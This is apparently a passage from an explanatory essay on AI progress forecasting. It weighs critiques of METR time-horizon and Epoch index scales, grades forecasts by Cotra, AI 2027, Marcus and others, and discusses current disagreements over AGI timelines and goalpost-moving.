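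More sophisticated measures have the same problem. Epoch's Capabilities Index uses an S-shaped curve to convert benchmark scores into a single number. The choice of curve determines how large each step looks, and other curves fit the data about equally well. METR's horizon may have this problem too, even though it is measured in hours, which seem more objective. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them, in which case steady progress on METR's tasks would appear as exponential growth in hours. On METR's chart, solving another 6% of the tasks corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

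Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released a few months later, had one of 719. Lewis also shows that if the horizon in hours measured capability directly, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5.

Lewis's argument also affects which doubling time to use. METR's horizon and Epoch's index both began rising faster in 2024. The mix of tasks in each could have made its line steeper without any change in the pace of progress, so the two may not be the separate confirmations of a speed-up that many people took them for. Lewis points out that METR's suite joins very short tasks to longer ones that probably separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Around the same time, Epoch's index added many new benchmarks for mathematics and multi-step reasoning, at which the newest models were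 especially good. Lewis calls his evidence for this effect far from conclusive, but METR's new suite in November could have had a similar one.

Few comments on Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* oppose it outright. One commenter writes that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad alternative. The same commenter likes revenue but notes that, if the trend continued, Anthropic would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years. Another commenter is fairly sure that the index and the time horizon express the same thing in different units. A related post, *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem*, is less critical of time horizons because they estimate a real quantity directly, whereas the designers of an ordinary benchmark can stretch or squeeze its scale by choosing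 which tasks to include.

Lewis's argument is convincing against statements such as "twice as capable" or "the biggest leap yet", but weaker against the dates in the table. Whether AI can complete half of a set of month-long tasks doesn't depend on the scale, and if the test score and the logarithm of the horizon rise together, extending a straight line through either gives the same date. The difficulty returns with the claim that a 167-hour horizon means AI can replace programmers, which needs evidence beyond the chart.

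### Do the tasks resemble the work?

That evidence is weakest outside software. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If those horizons double at the same rate, they are about 19 to 24 months behind with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or three to four years behind with a doubling time of seven months. For making coffee in a real kitchen, METR put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about two minutes.

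Long horizons are also hard to interpret within software. Most projects that take months require people to work together, and METR's older suite had no tasks in which an agent talks with a person. METR therefore can't say whether a three-year horizon would mean AI could replace an employee who has a manager, or do the whole job unsupervised.

Each doubling doesn't halve the remaining human work either. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so helping it takes longer each time. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't predict whether a model could do it, although expensive jobs presumably take people longer. The METR researcher who reports this doesn't know why.

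### How earlier forecasts turned out

In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she decided that 24 was much too low and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December, if METR could measure it. In November METR's figure was about 40 hours. Her first forecast was too low and her revised one seems to have been too high, though METR changed its tasks in between.

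Cotra had also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, in five pairs. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. *Hurtling through 2026* is her assessment of them in August, made with a lot of help from two of the AI models themselves. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives these verdicts:

| Field | Easier task | Harder task |
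|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a short film that could pass for a festival entry: not yet |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably possible | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: not yet |
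| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish: done in spirit |

Overall, Cotra thought AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She warned that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

Cotra first announced that AI had clearly managed the journal paper. Several people replied that agents could prove the theorems but couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, but she had written "write a paper", so she now calls the result ambiguous. It is also unclear whether AI has organized a party, because the two models gave different answers about whether this had probably happened without anybody documenting it. Cotra agreed with the more skeptical answer.

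The best-known forecast on the fast side is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent in the course of 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the forecasters' assessment of their own work. They found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario:

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
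|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% figure depends on how one combines the predictions. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. The time horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace implied by the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid takeoff forecast for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

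The scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 look mixed so far. One version implied a time horizon of about three working weeks at 80% reliability, whereas METR's recent figure is one week at only 50% reliability. But the scenario also predicted that AI would make AI software progress 1.9 times as fast by then, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, although the two don't quite measure the same thing.

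Surveyed forecasters made similar errors about 2025. They expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but it scored 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which was about twice what they predicted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which analyzes the survey, connects it with the same worldview as *AI 2027*.

Some bold predictions failed. *2025 in AI predictions* judges Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 to be mostly false. It also records Aidan McLau's 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, but Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, less than 11 months after the deadline. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that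 he had thought there were reasonable arguments that the horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025. It was a little over two hours at that point and passed eight about six months later.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three of the essay's major predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. The scorecard lists the evidence that would change each verdict.

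Marcus's record is mixed too. In 2025, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR's vertical axis was so arbitrary that nobody could use the graph to make predictions. Extending the seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to September 2026 would have given a horizon of about six hours, while METR's figure for that month's best model was about 40 hours. The graph was a poor guide to the number, but it underestimated progress.

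Marcus and Davis had a stronger case when they doubted that the trend applied beyond software. They asked where songwriting would go on the graph, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent about five years on "Hallelujah". METR has since found that its horizons differ enormously between fields. Marcus and Davis also ridiculed a claim that within a year AI would do "a reasonable job" on most messy mental tasks that take people more than an hour. Epoch's tests in October 2026 suggest that AI still fell short of an employer's standard on such work, though "reasonable" is vague enough that whoever made the claim could disagree.

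By May 2026 Marcus was calling Claude Code "a real advance" and Claude Mythos Preview very good at coding. He still objected that success half the time is a low bar, and that the methods behind the gains probably work best where a computer can check the answer. METR's November tests, in which models did worst on tasks that call for judgment, support the second objection. He also guessed that Mythos would complete less than 20% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which is a useful forecast because a test can prove it wrong.

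### Where forecasters disagree now

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts AGI two to three years away, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity. Shane Legg, another co-founder, gives a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November.

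Ege Erdil, whose 2023 paper found explosive growth plausible, is more cautious about dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Legg's forecast of Minimal AGI in 2027 and Erdil's forecast of full automation in 2040 could both be right, because a system could have ordinary human mental abilities long before machines did all the work. Full automation includes physical jobs, and Benjie Holson thinks home robots are at least six years away, even after shortening his estimate.

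Forecasters who expect early dates and those who expect late ones disagree on a few questions. One is whether success in mathematics and coding will carry over to work that no computer can check. Mathematics was a major reason Patel changed his mind, so he is assuming that much of that success will carry over. Another is whether AI research will become self-sustaining. Extending the current trend gives dates that are too late if it does, but may give dates that are too early if experiments and computing power hold the research back.

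People also differ on how long organizations will take to put AI capabilities to use. Someone who expects them to adapt within a year or two will forecast full automation soon after AGI, while someone who expects a delay as long as factories took to adopt electricity will forecast it decades later.

Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI, which is a reason to ask for their evidence but doesn't mean they are wrong. Patel and Erdil looked at much the same public results in the same month but arrived at very different dates.

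### Moving goalposts

When a prediction fails or comes true uncomfortably soon, people are tempted to change what counts as fulfilling it. Skeptics do this by raising the standard after AI has met it. For example, someone might say that only real intelligence could prove a famous theorem, then dismiss theorem proving as mere search once AI has done it. Enthusiasts lower the standard instead, as when someone who promised AI that could do any job uses the term AGI for a chatbot that can't.

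Changing a forecast is different from changing the event it predicts. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025, Cotra raised her forecast within weeks, and Patel moved his date earlier. All three said openly what had changed their minds, and they kept predicting much the same events.

Changing the test can be reasonable. For example, researchers were right to look for a better test of thinking than chess after Deep Blue's win. The change is fair if they can explain why the old test failed and would have accepted that explanation whichever side it helped. It is more convincing if they name the next test before anyone knows the result.

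Soon after announcing their bet, Marcus and Brundage made the task about proofs easier and the one about obituaries harder, by requiring obituaries as good as those in The New York Times. Both men accepted the changes three years before the deadline, when neither could know whom they would help. The judges could now define "bug-free" and "reliably" in the same way, by announcing before anyone submits a system how many programs they will commission and how many faults they will tolerate.
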